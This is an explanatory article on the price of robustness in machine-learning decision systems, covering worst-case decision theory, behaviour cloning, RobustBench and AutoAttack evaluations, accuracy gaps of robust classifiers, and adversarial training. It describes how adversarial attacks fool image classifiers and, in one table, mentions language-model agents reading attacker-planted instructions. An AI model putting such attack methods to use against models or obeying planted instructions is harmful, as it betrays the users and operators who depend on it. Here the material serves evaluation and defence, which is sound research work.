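# What Robustness Costs in Machine Learning for Decision-Making

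## What robustness means for a decision system, and why training usually starts from labelled examples

A machine-learning system is robust if it continues to perform acceptably when conditions differ from the ones its designers planned for. For example, spammers may reword their messages to get past a filter, or a hospital with older patients may adopt a model trained on data from younger ones. Engineers can prepare a system for such changes during training, but this usually makes it perform somewhat worse under ordinary conditions. Statisticians and control engineers were working on this trade-off decades before neural networks came into wide use, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

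### Decisions, losses and the worst case

A decision system receives information about a case and chooses an action, such as granting or refusing a loan, or delivering or blocking a message. A loss is a number that measures how bad the chosen action was, given the facts of the case. For a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories, the simplest loss is 0 for the right category and 1 for a wrong one. A label is the right answer for a past case, which a person wrote down or later events revealed.

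Standard training searches for the model with the lowest average loss on a collection of labelled examples. If $x_i$ is the information about case $i$, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It works well when the future resembles the training examples. Small errors in the probabilities behind the average can make the result badly wrong, because the option that looks best on estimated figures often owes part of its lead to errors in the estimates. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) notes that several fields found this effect independently and gave it different names. Decision analysts call it the optimiser's curse, and machine-learning researchers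 call it overfitting.

Robust training changes the objective. The engineer first writes down an uncertainty set $U$, the range of conditions the system must withstand, and then looks for the model that does least badly under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{u \in U} \ L(\theta, u).$$

$L(\theta,u)$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ under condition $u$. The inner maximum is a given model's loss under its worst condition, and the outer minimum selects the model for which that loss is smallest.

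The meaning of $u$ depends on what the system must be robust to. For an attacker, $u$ is a set of changes to the inputs, and the uncertainty set is called the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much and with what knowledge. Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by searching, at each step, for the altered inputs on which the current model performs worst, and trains on those. For distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system meets in use, $u$ is a whole probability distribution and the method is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). For a robot, $u$ might be the weight of an object or the friction of a floor.

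One member of $U$ is the nominal condition $u_0$, the ordinary situation the designers had in mind. Nominal performance is how well the system does under $u_0$, and robust performance is how well it does under the worst member of $U$. For a classifier under attack, these are its clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

The worst-case rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, and treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of a single decision problem. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing the share $p$ of defective units. The right decision is to reject if $p$ is above some threshold $p_0$ and to accept if it is below. The loss from a wrong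 decision grows with the distance between $p$ and $p_0$. Wald calls the expected loss plus the cost of inspecting the "risk" of a decision rule.

If the inspector knows how often each value of $p$ occurs, the natural rule minimises the average risk, which Wald calls a Bayes solution. Without that knowledge, the inspector can minimise the largest risk over all possible values of $p$, which is the minimax solution. Wald also showed that the problem can be seen as a game between two players with opposed interests, in which the opponent picks the state of the world. The same idea applied to gains instead of losses is called the maximin rule, which chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest.

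### The price of robustness

Robustness has a price whenever the model that is best in the worst case is not also best in the ordinary one. Let $\theta_{\text{std}}$ be the best model for nominal conditions and $\theta_{\text{rob}}$ the solution of the worst-case problem. The price of robustness is the nominal performance given up by using the robust one:

$$\text{price} = L(\theta_{\text{rob}}, u_0) - L(\theta_{\text{std}}, u_0).$$

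For accuracy, where more is better, the subtraction runs the other way. A short chain of inequalities places the price among the other quantities:

$$L(\theta_{\text{std}},u_0) \;\le\; L(\theta_{\text{rob}},u_0) \;\le\; \max_{u\in U} L(\theta_{\text{rob}},u) \;\le\; \max_{u\in U} L(\theta_{\text{std}},u).$$

The left-hand step holds because the standard model is the best possible under nominal conditions, the middle step because $u_0$ belongs to $U$, and the right-hand step because the robust model minimises the maximum. In theory, then, the price is never negative, but a measured price can be, because actual training uses limited data and an imperfect search.

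In an example with invented figures, a bank can offer an applicant a full loan, a smaller secured loan, or nothing. The full loan earns €100 if the borrower repays and loses €500 if not, while the secured loan earns €40 or loses €120. In ordinary times 90% of similar applicants repay, and in a downturn 80% do.

| Action | Expected profit, ordinary times (90% repay) | Expected profit, downturn (80% repay) |
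|---|---|---|
| Full loan | €40 | −€20 |
| Secured loan | €24 | €8 |
| Refusal | €0 | €0 |

The full loan is the best choice in ordinary times, but the secured loan is the best choice for the worst case because it still makes €8 in the downturn. Choosing the secured loan costs the bank €40 − €24 = €16 per applicant in ordinary times and leaves it €28 better off if the downturn comes.

The price of robustness depends heavily on how wide the bank makes the uncertainty set. If it prepares only for repayment rates down to 88%, the full loan is still the best choice and robustness costs nothing. If it prepares for rates down to 70%, even the secured loan loses €8 in the worst case, so the bank refuses everyone and the price rises to €40. A price of robustness therefore means little unless the uncertainty set is reported with it.

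The result also depends on how loss is defined. In Wald's inspection problem, the right decision has zero loss whatever the share of defects, so the loss measures how much worse a decision is than the best available one (later writers call this regret). If we measure the bank's losses this way, with rates between 70% and 90%, the worst loss is €40 for refusal (the profit forgone in ordinary times), €16 for the secured loan and €80 for the full loan. The worst-case rule now picks the secured loan and the price drops back to €16, although the borrowers are the same as in the previous calculation.

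Bertsimas and Sim introduced the term "price of robustness" in 2004 in work on optimisation. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) refines the calculation in a way that also applies to other systems. A chemical plant has features that engineers must fix before they know the true conditions, such as equipment size, and settings that operators can adjust later, such as reactor temperature. To price a robust design fairly, the engineers keep the equipment, return the uncertain quantities to their nominal values, choose the best settings for that case, and compare the result with the ordinary optimum. Using the design's worst-case figure in this comparison would overstate the price, because operators in ordinary conditions will not run the plant as if the worst had happened. If the design has several goals, such as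 cost and environmental impact, each has its own price.

### What a label makes possible

Most robust learning methods start from labelled examples, although the worst-case objective itself includes no labels. The main reason is the inner maximum. Finding the worst condition for a model requires computing its loss under conditions that never occurred, for answers it never gave. A label makes this possible. Once an image is labelled as a stop sign, the loss of every possible answer is known, 0 for "stop sign" and 1 for any other. A program can then alter the image thousands of times, run the model on each version and compute the loss without anyone checking the result.

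Unlike labelled examples, a log of past actions and their results gives only partial feedback, meaning it shows the outcome of the action taken but not of the alternatives. If a website shows a visitor one advertisement and the visitor ignores it, the log records the loss for that advertisement but not for the others. Computing an inner maximum over such data requires losses that the log doesn't contain.

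The stop-sign case assumes that the label stays correct for every image in the uncertainty set. This holds if only a few pixels can change. But if the set is wide enough to include images where the sign has been painted over as a speed limit, the stop-sign label is wrong for those images, and robust training will push the model towards wrong answers.

Labels also let engineers measure how much ordinary performance a model loses by being made robust. They run the standard and robust models on labelled cases held out from training and compare the results. They can then alter the same cases within the threat model and measure robust performance with the same labels. In classification, common losses vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so the training program can compute which small adjustment reduces the loss fastest (this is gradient training). The same calculation can also show which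 change to the input raises the loss fastest. Researchers can also draw on a large body of theory about averages over labelled samples, and on public labelled datasets that let different groups report comparable results.

In *Bridging the gap*, a 2024 review of automated decisions in public services, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues describe the usual design for decisions about people. A supervised model, meaning one trained on labelled cases, predicts an outcome from historical records, and a rule turns the prediction into an action, such as helping the people with the highest predicted risk. They criticise this design for assuming that the data are stable and that the link between prediction and decision is simple.

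Robustness does not require labels, and robust optimisation and robust control both developed without them. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, Soyster proposed optimising against the worst value in a set in 1973, but the idea received little attention until the late 1990s. Scarf had already studied an early case of DRO in 1958, in which a seller must decide how much to stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Control engineers independently developed methods for keeping a system stable, and performing well, when its physical parameters vary. These fields relied on a model of the problem, with equations that give how well any decision performs under any parameter value. Plant designers at the research institute Fraunhofer ITWM and the chemical company BASF work this way too. They find the best design for the nominal scenario and simulate it under a list of other scenarios. They then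 add to the optimisation whichever scenario made an objective worse than expected or broke a constraint, and solve again until they find no new one.

So the common requirement is a way to work out the loss of an untried action under an untried condition. Engineers calculate it from physics or accounting. Where no trustworthy equations exist, as with photographs, speech or email text, labels are usually the cheapest substitute. Engineers who rely on a simulation can still get the worst case wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

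### Recasting decisions as prediction

The convenience of labels is great enough that researchers also turn problems with no natural labels into supervised ones. The simplest way is behaviour cloning. Someone records an expert driving a car or guiding a robot arm, and the learner treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. A policy, in this vocabulary, is a rule that maps situations to actions. Training maximises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions:

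$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ the history so far, $g$ the task and $a$ the action that the expert took. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, give the loss in this form.

When a policy learns from demonstrations, though, the label records what the expert did. The loss therefore measures disagreement with the expert, which can differ a good deal from harm. Gao and colleagues describe a cup that one demonstrator lifts by the handle and another by the rim. Both grasps work, but a policy that minimises squared error learns their average and grips neither the handle nor the rim. On one insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, a method that can represent several distinct good actions succeeded 83.3% of the time, against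 6.7% for squared-error regression.

A policy that copies experts can also learn the wrong cue. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) considers experts who act on a variable that the learner can only measure imperfectly. A cloned policy that uses the measurement may predict the expert's choices very well in training, then fail when the measuring process changes, because it relied on a correlation that was not a fixed feature of the task.

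The best-known problem with behaviour cloning arises even with clean demonstrations. Unlike a prediction in ordinary image classification, a policy's action changes the situation it faces next. A slightly misaligned grasp produces a view of the cup that no demonstration contains, so the policy has no label to guide it and its next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error, a distribution shift that the policy itself causes.

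A cloned policy's expected loss can grow with the square of the length of the run, which is the bound that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) states for behaviour cloning. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step while it stays in situations the expert visited, each error adds one unit of loss, and a run lasts 100 steps. If errors don't affect later steps, the expected loss is 0.1 per run. If the first error instead sends the policy somewhere it never recovers from, all later steps go wrong too, and the expected loss can approach 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5.

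The bound describes a possible outcome, and how much error to expect depends on the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews the theory. With a discrete set of situations and actions, the error grows at most quadratically with the length of the task, and a 2024 result removes the harmful dependence on length by changing the loss. With continuous motion, as in robotics, a 2025 result shows that the error can grow exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. The remaining options are to change the data, for instance by adding noise while the expert demonstrates so that the recordings include recoveries, or to change the execution by having the policy commit to several actions at a time.

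Another remedy is to collect more labels where the policy needs them. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the learned policy act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the effect as closing the gap between the situations in training and the ones the policy produces. Under suitable assumptions, the loss then grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. The method requires the expert's time, and Gao and colleagues point out that the improved bounds depend on the policy being able to reach a low loss in the situations it visits. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses cases where no expert is available: the policy may abstain when the way the world responds to its actions has changed.

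Held-out labels can mislead anyone judging such a system, because they come from the expert's runs and so test the policy only in situations the expert encountered. Gao and colleagues report that in robomimic, a comparison of robot-learning methods, a low loss on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot completed the task. Only full runs show whether it does.

Return-conditioned learning is another approach. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system by rewarding good results, but the return-conditioned version trains a model on a log of past runs to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed (the return). In use, the operator enters a high return and the model outputs the kind of action that preceded such returns in the log. Decision Transformer is a well-known example. The method needs no expert, and it can use mediocre runs because their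 returns label them as mediocre. However, the policy still cannot go far beyond the behaviour in the log.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that the method fails in stochastic environments, where the same action can lead to different results. In the bank example, only full loans to people who repaid returned €100, so a model asked for €100 will recommend a full loan to every applicant. That includes an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying, on whom the bank should expect to lose €380. The model treats luck as if it were a result of the action. This is close to the opposite of a worst-case rule, because asking for a high return amounts to assuming good luck.

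*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) reports that return-conditioned supervised learning has succeeded mainly in deterministic environments with demonstrations close to expert level. It also discusses a fix that groups similar runs and conditions on each group's average return. This removes some of the effect of luck but can blend two quite different behaviours with the same average. Later work, such as *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), estimates from the data which return is realistically achievable in each situation and uses that as the target. These fixes help, but each adds an estimate that can be wrong and loses some of the simplicity that made the supervised method attractive.

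### Where labels run out: a loan application

The bank's own records are a natural source of training data because each past borrower has an application form and, eventually, a label showing whether they repaid. But a model trained on these records can still go wrong in ways that higher accuracy on them will not reveal.

Labels that are accurate for past borrowers can be a poor guide to new applicants, for example when the labels come from years of low unemployment and the applicants arrive after a factory closes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues distinguish a change in who applies from a change in how the facts on the form relate to the outcome, and regard the second as harder to deal with. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their review, reports that the Framingham heart-disease risk models, which rest on data from the second half of the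 twentieth century, overestimated risk in European populations, possibly because preventive treatment had improved since. Applicants may also adapt, changing whatever raises their score without becoming more likely to repay. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) tries to prepare for such changes by training against the worst of a set of plausible populations. A common measure of robustness is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

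The bank sees repayment only for loans it granted, so the applicants it turned down have no label. Suppose loan officers used to approve applicants with no credit history only when they made a strong impression in person, and nearly all of those repaid. The form does not record the impression, so a model trained on these records will rate applicants without a credit history as safe. More records of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The same problem arises in the public sector, where Fischer Abaigar and colleagues describe caseworkers who assign support programmes to jobseekers they perceive as motivated, which makes the programmes look better than they are.

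A lender that adds caution to its model and measures the result on its own records will also tend to underestimate what the caution cost. The records show a default within months, but they never show the profit lost by rejecting someone who would have repaid. Methods for partial feedback estimate the missing outcomes or give more weight to the rare informative cases. Many of them also add pessimism, which means choosing the action with the best cautious estimate instead of the best average one.

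Even the labels the bank has may only stand in for the outcome it wants to predict. Waiting ten years to see whether a mortgage is repaid is impractical, so the bank might use a missed payment in the first year as the label. This is a weak label, meaning one from an indirect or unreliable source. Fischer Abaigar and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a health algorithm used expected medical cost as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money was spent on their care at the same level of illness.

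Finally, some of the bank's decisions have no correct answer to record. If a borrower loses her job and asks for new terms, several repayment plans would be defensible, each weighing her hardship against the bank's losses differently. Similarly, no later event will show which wording of a refusal letter was right, but a loan officer or a customer who sees two versions can usually say which is better. Records of such judgements are preference data. A common next step is to fit a reward model, which can score any option and is trained to score the preferred ones higher, and to use its scores in place of labels. The training program then has a loss for every answer, but the score is a guess for answers unlike any that people compared. Gao and colleagues warn that a reward source that is accurate on existing records can become unreliable once training drives the policy towards new situations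 or towards shortcuts in the score.

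## Measuring the cost against the right baseline

Measuring how much performance a model loses by being made robust requires comparing it with a similar model that lacks the protection, but papers on robust models usually report figures only for the robust one. If a robust image classifier gets 84% of ordinary test images right, readers can't tell from that alone whether the protection lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Image classification is a good field in which to look for the missing comparison, because researchers have tested many robust models on the same few public datasets.

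The measurement has four steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Measure the robust model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy on held-out images.
3. Choose a non-robust model as the reference and find its clean accuracy on the same test set.
4. Report the difference, and name the threat model and the reference alongside it.

Most researchers use the threat models that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. The threat model "ℓ∞ 8/255" lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps, which a person barely notices. The alternative, "ℓ2 0.5", rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5. A small 32 × 32 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each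 one by only about 2.3 steps, though the attacker may also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

The threat model has to come first because robustness to one kind of change says little about another. In the guide to the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues test four classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model gets 74.4% right, and three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks get between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of image corruption, adversarial training does help on this dataset.)

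### How RobustBench estimates robust accuracy

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for large networks, because an image counts only if the classifier gets it right under every change the threat model allows. Researchers therefore attack the model and count the images on which the attack fails. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of those images.

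A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, but for most models that bound is far too low to be useful. One exception on the RobustBench leaderboard is a five-layer network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

The standard attack before 2020 was projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss responds to each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness figures to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss, which becomes almost flat when the classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying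 all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and the network looks robust.

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD with the existing loss; Auto-PGD with a new loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision; and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool the model on. The user sets no parameters, so a developer can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

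In the software guide's example, the model classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack causes errors on 19 of those, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. Plain PGD gives 58% on the same images. The leaderboard figure for this model is 59.53%, and the difference from 52% is mostly due to testing on only 50 images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower.

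AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, so Croce and colleagues took precautions. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input, since these features often defeat the attack without making the model more robust. They also flag any model whose robust accuracy Square Attack lowers by more than a further 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. This rule was prompted by a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

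The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the best-known figure, which is the lowest anyone has found. One entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker prepares the altered images on the older network it was built from. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) used an automatic search to assemble a different set of attacks and tested it on 45 leaderboard defences. For 29 of them, the new set found lower robustness than the best evaluation known at the time. The problem is worse for defences outside RobustBench's rules. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of systems that clean each image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) before classifying it.

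Small differences in procedure also change the figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened AutoAttack that left out one attack and ran 40 steps instead of 100, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-measured published ImageNet models on 1,000 images. One of them scored 79.1% clean and 53.1% robust, against 77.76% and 51.56% in the RobustBench tables. Differences of a point or two between papers are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models.

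### The gap across 186 robust models

RobustBench ranks robust models against each other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares them with non-robust models. It takes all 186 robust models from four RobustBench tracks, each a combination of dataset and threat model, and subtracts a non-robust reference accuracy from each model's clean accuracy. A gap of −12 means that the robust model's clean accuracy is 12 points below the reference.

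CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000. Most reference accuracies come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. They include the best accuracy on record, the median, and the best as of the year the robust model appeared. The matched reference is the published accuracy of a standard model with the same architecture, or a similar one if there is no exact match.

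| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same year's best | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 |
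| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 |

The choice of baseline year makes almost no difference because the record accuracies are old. Standard models reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 in 2019. Using the median as the baseline matters a great deal on ImageNet, where the 105 recorded results range from 38.1% to 91.0%, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, where the site lists only about 20 results and nearly all are excellent.

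Averages over a whole leaderboard include old and weak models. Bunzel also reports the ten most robust models on each track, this time comparing them with results that the site marks as using no extra training data.

| Track | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust | Gap to best | Gap to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 |
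| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, the most robust models lose about half as much accuracy as the average for the track, so they are also among the more accurate ones. Better training methods and more data have improved both robustness and accuracy. On ImageNet, robust models trailed the best standard model of the same year by an average of 25.0 points in 2019 and 13.7 points in 2024.

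### One model, eight answers

The tenth model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard shows how much the choice of baseline matters. This 2023 model is a WideResNet-28-10, a common design with 28 layers, each ten times the basic width. It was trained with 20 million synthetic images and has a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%.

| Non-robust reference | Reference accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
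| Best on record | 99.50% | −7.06 |
| Best as of 2023 | 99.50% | −7.06 |
| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | −6.84 |
| Median of the ten best, no extra data | 99.10% | −6.66 |
| Median | 98.90% | −6.46 |
| Median, no extra data | 98.70% | −6.26 |
| Same architecture, accuracy in its original paper | 96.00% | −3.56 |
| Same architecture, RobustBench's own standard model | 94.78% | −2.34 |

The measured accuracy cost of robustness varies by a factor of three depending on the baseline. The difference is larger when counting mistakes, which are what users notice. The robust model misclassifies 7.56% of ordinary images, which is 45% more images than RobustBench's standard model and about 15 times as many as the best model on record.

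The right row to use as a baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that could deploy any classifier should compare with the best one it could actually run. An engineer whose hardware only fits a WideResNet-28-10 should compare with a standard model of the same architecture. For a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of robust training, even the matched rows are not quite right, because the robust model was trained on 20 million additional images and the standard ones were not. A standard network trained on the same images might score higher, in which case the gap due to robust training is more than 3.56 points.

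### How far to trust the references

The matched column is less clearly the fairest than it looks, because 94 of its 184 matches are substitutes. In those cases Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact one. All 94 are on the CIFAR tracks, and the ImageNet matches are all direct, so the ImageNet figure of −8.52 is the most reliable of the four matched figures. Even there he used the accuracies from the original training recipes, and newer recipes would probably widen the gap.

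The substitute baselines can make the accuracy loss look larger or smaller than it is. For the large WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel uses the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, 95.34% on CIFAR-10. This is lower than the 96.00% he uses for the WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller than the WideResNet-70-16, so he probably underestimates the accuracy loss for the largest models. The low baseline also explains why a few of the ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10 appear more accurate than their baseline, by up to 0.40 points.

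Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison seems to contain an outright error. He puts the top model, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its substitute baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 figure. His CIFAR-100 reference for a WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, which would put the top model 5.62 points behind. The largest matched gap on the track, −34.48, is consistent with the same mistake. The average of the ten direct matches, −13.96, is safer to quote for CIFAR-100. Restricting the two CIFAR-10 tracks to direct matches changes little (−7.92 and −4.04).

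The leaderboard bests have a different weakness because they come from models with other designs and far more training data. The filter for extra data should exclude models trained on it, yet the best accuracy is identical with and without the filter on all three datasets. For CIFAR-10 that figure is 99.50%, the same as *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports for a very large network that Google researchers first trained on some 300 million images. The "no extra data" reference is therefore probably mislabelled. Bunzel warns that the site's labels are imperfect.

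The measured gap also depends on which robust models are included. Four of the 98 on the main CIFAR-10 track have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they gave up clean accuracy for almost no protection. The five-layer network with the proven guarantee has a clean accuracy 54.77 points below that of the best standard model, and it alone raises the track's average gap by almost half a point. Bunzel ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which puts a model using a technique called MeanSparse first on every track. Attacks adapted to MeanSparse have since lowered all four scores, for example from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and, according to RobustBench, from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100. Other models now lead every track, but their clean accuracies are similar to those of the MeanSparse models, so the gaps barely change.

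The list also ends in 2024 and omits some strong systems. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images, well above anything in the RobustBench tables. It is safer to take VanillaBench numbers from its tables than from its figure captions, because one caption states that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, and the tables contradict this by more than 30 points.

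These problems affect the size of the loss, but not whether it exists, since it appears against every kind of reference. The best way to measure it is to train both models in one laboratory, with the same architecture, data and effort. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes such a pair on CIFAR-10, with 94.1% clean accuracy for the standard model and 87.8% for the adversarially trained one, a loss of 6.3 points. Under attack at 8/255, the robust model keeps 61.6% accuracy and the standard one 0.7%, but at 16/255 the robust model keeps only 14.2%. How much robustness comes with the 6.3-point loss therefore depends on the strength of the attack.

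Robust models can also have less reliable confidence estimates on unperturbed data. Croce and colleagues compared classifiers' confidence with how often they were right. The average mismatch was 4% for the standard model and 21% for the ℓ∞-robust models, most of which were underconfident. A simple rescaling after training removed much but not all of the difference. Such mismatches matter to a bank that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities, but not to a system that only needs the top category.

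### The same measurement for other systems

Systems that do not classify have no clean accuracy, but the four steps still apply once the engineer finds an equivalent measure. The baseline should again be the performance the same builder could have achieved without the protection.

| System | Nominal measure | Robust measure | Non-robust reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off decision from a forecast, such as how much to stock | Decision cost when the forecast holds | Decision cost under the worst forecast in the uncertainty set | The decision that is cheapest for the forecast itself |
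| Policy that acts over many steps, such as a robot controller | Return in the nominal environment | Return in the worst environment in the set | A policy trained for the nominal environment alone |
| Language-model agent that may read instructions planted by an attacker | Share of benign tasks completed | Share of attacks that fail | The same agent without the defence |
| Chat assistant trained to turn down harmful requests | Share of harmless requests wrongly refused | Share of harmful requests refused, including disguised ones | The same model before that training |

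## Training a classifier to withstand altered inputs

Most of the robust models in the VanillaBench comparison get their robustness from adversarial training. This method has several adjustable settings, and each affects clean accuracy, robust accuracy or computing cost.

### The training loop

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write the objective in the form most of the field uses:

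$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single colour value. For each batch of images, the program first runs the PGD attack against the current model, starting from a small random change and often taking ten steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on the altered images. The program has to repeat the attack for every batch because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the hardest ones.

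Each round of the search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ten rounds plus the weight update take eleven pairs of passes, compared with one in standard training. Developers without enough computing power for this often use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step and needs only two pairs. However, FGSM sometimes produces a model with no real protection.

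### Natural error, boundary error and the TRADES weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the dividing line between categories for a permitted change to push them across. No image counts toward both, so the two add up exactly to the robust error. The WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy has a natural error of 7.56% and a boundary error of 25.13%, so more than three quarters of its robust error comes from images it classifies correctly before they are altered.

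Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within $\epsilon$ of an edge. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and its robust error is also 50% because its answer never changes. Minimizing worst-case error therefore selects the second classifier, even though it is useless. The example is artificial, since a permitted change often changes the correct answer, and theorists disagree about whether real images force a similar choice.

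Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. Counts of errors give the training program no gradient to follow, so they replace them with a smooth loss $\phi$, which is small when its argument is large and positive. With two categories, a label $Y$ of −1 or +1 and a score $f(X)$ whose sign is the model's answer, the objective is

$$\min_f \ \mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}.$$

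The first term is small when the score on the unaltered image agrees with the label. The second is small when the score on the worst altered version agrees with the score on the unaltered image. Only the first term uses the label, so the classifier can also train on unlabelled images through the second.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. In the striped example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate but fragile classifier, and a very small one leads to the classifier that always answers "positive". Later papers usually multiply the second term by a weight called $\beta$ instead, so a larger $\beta$ means more robustness. Some call this multiplier $\lambda$, so a builder who copies a setting from a paper should first check which convention it uses.

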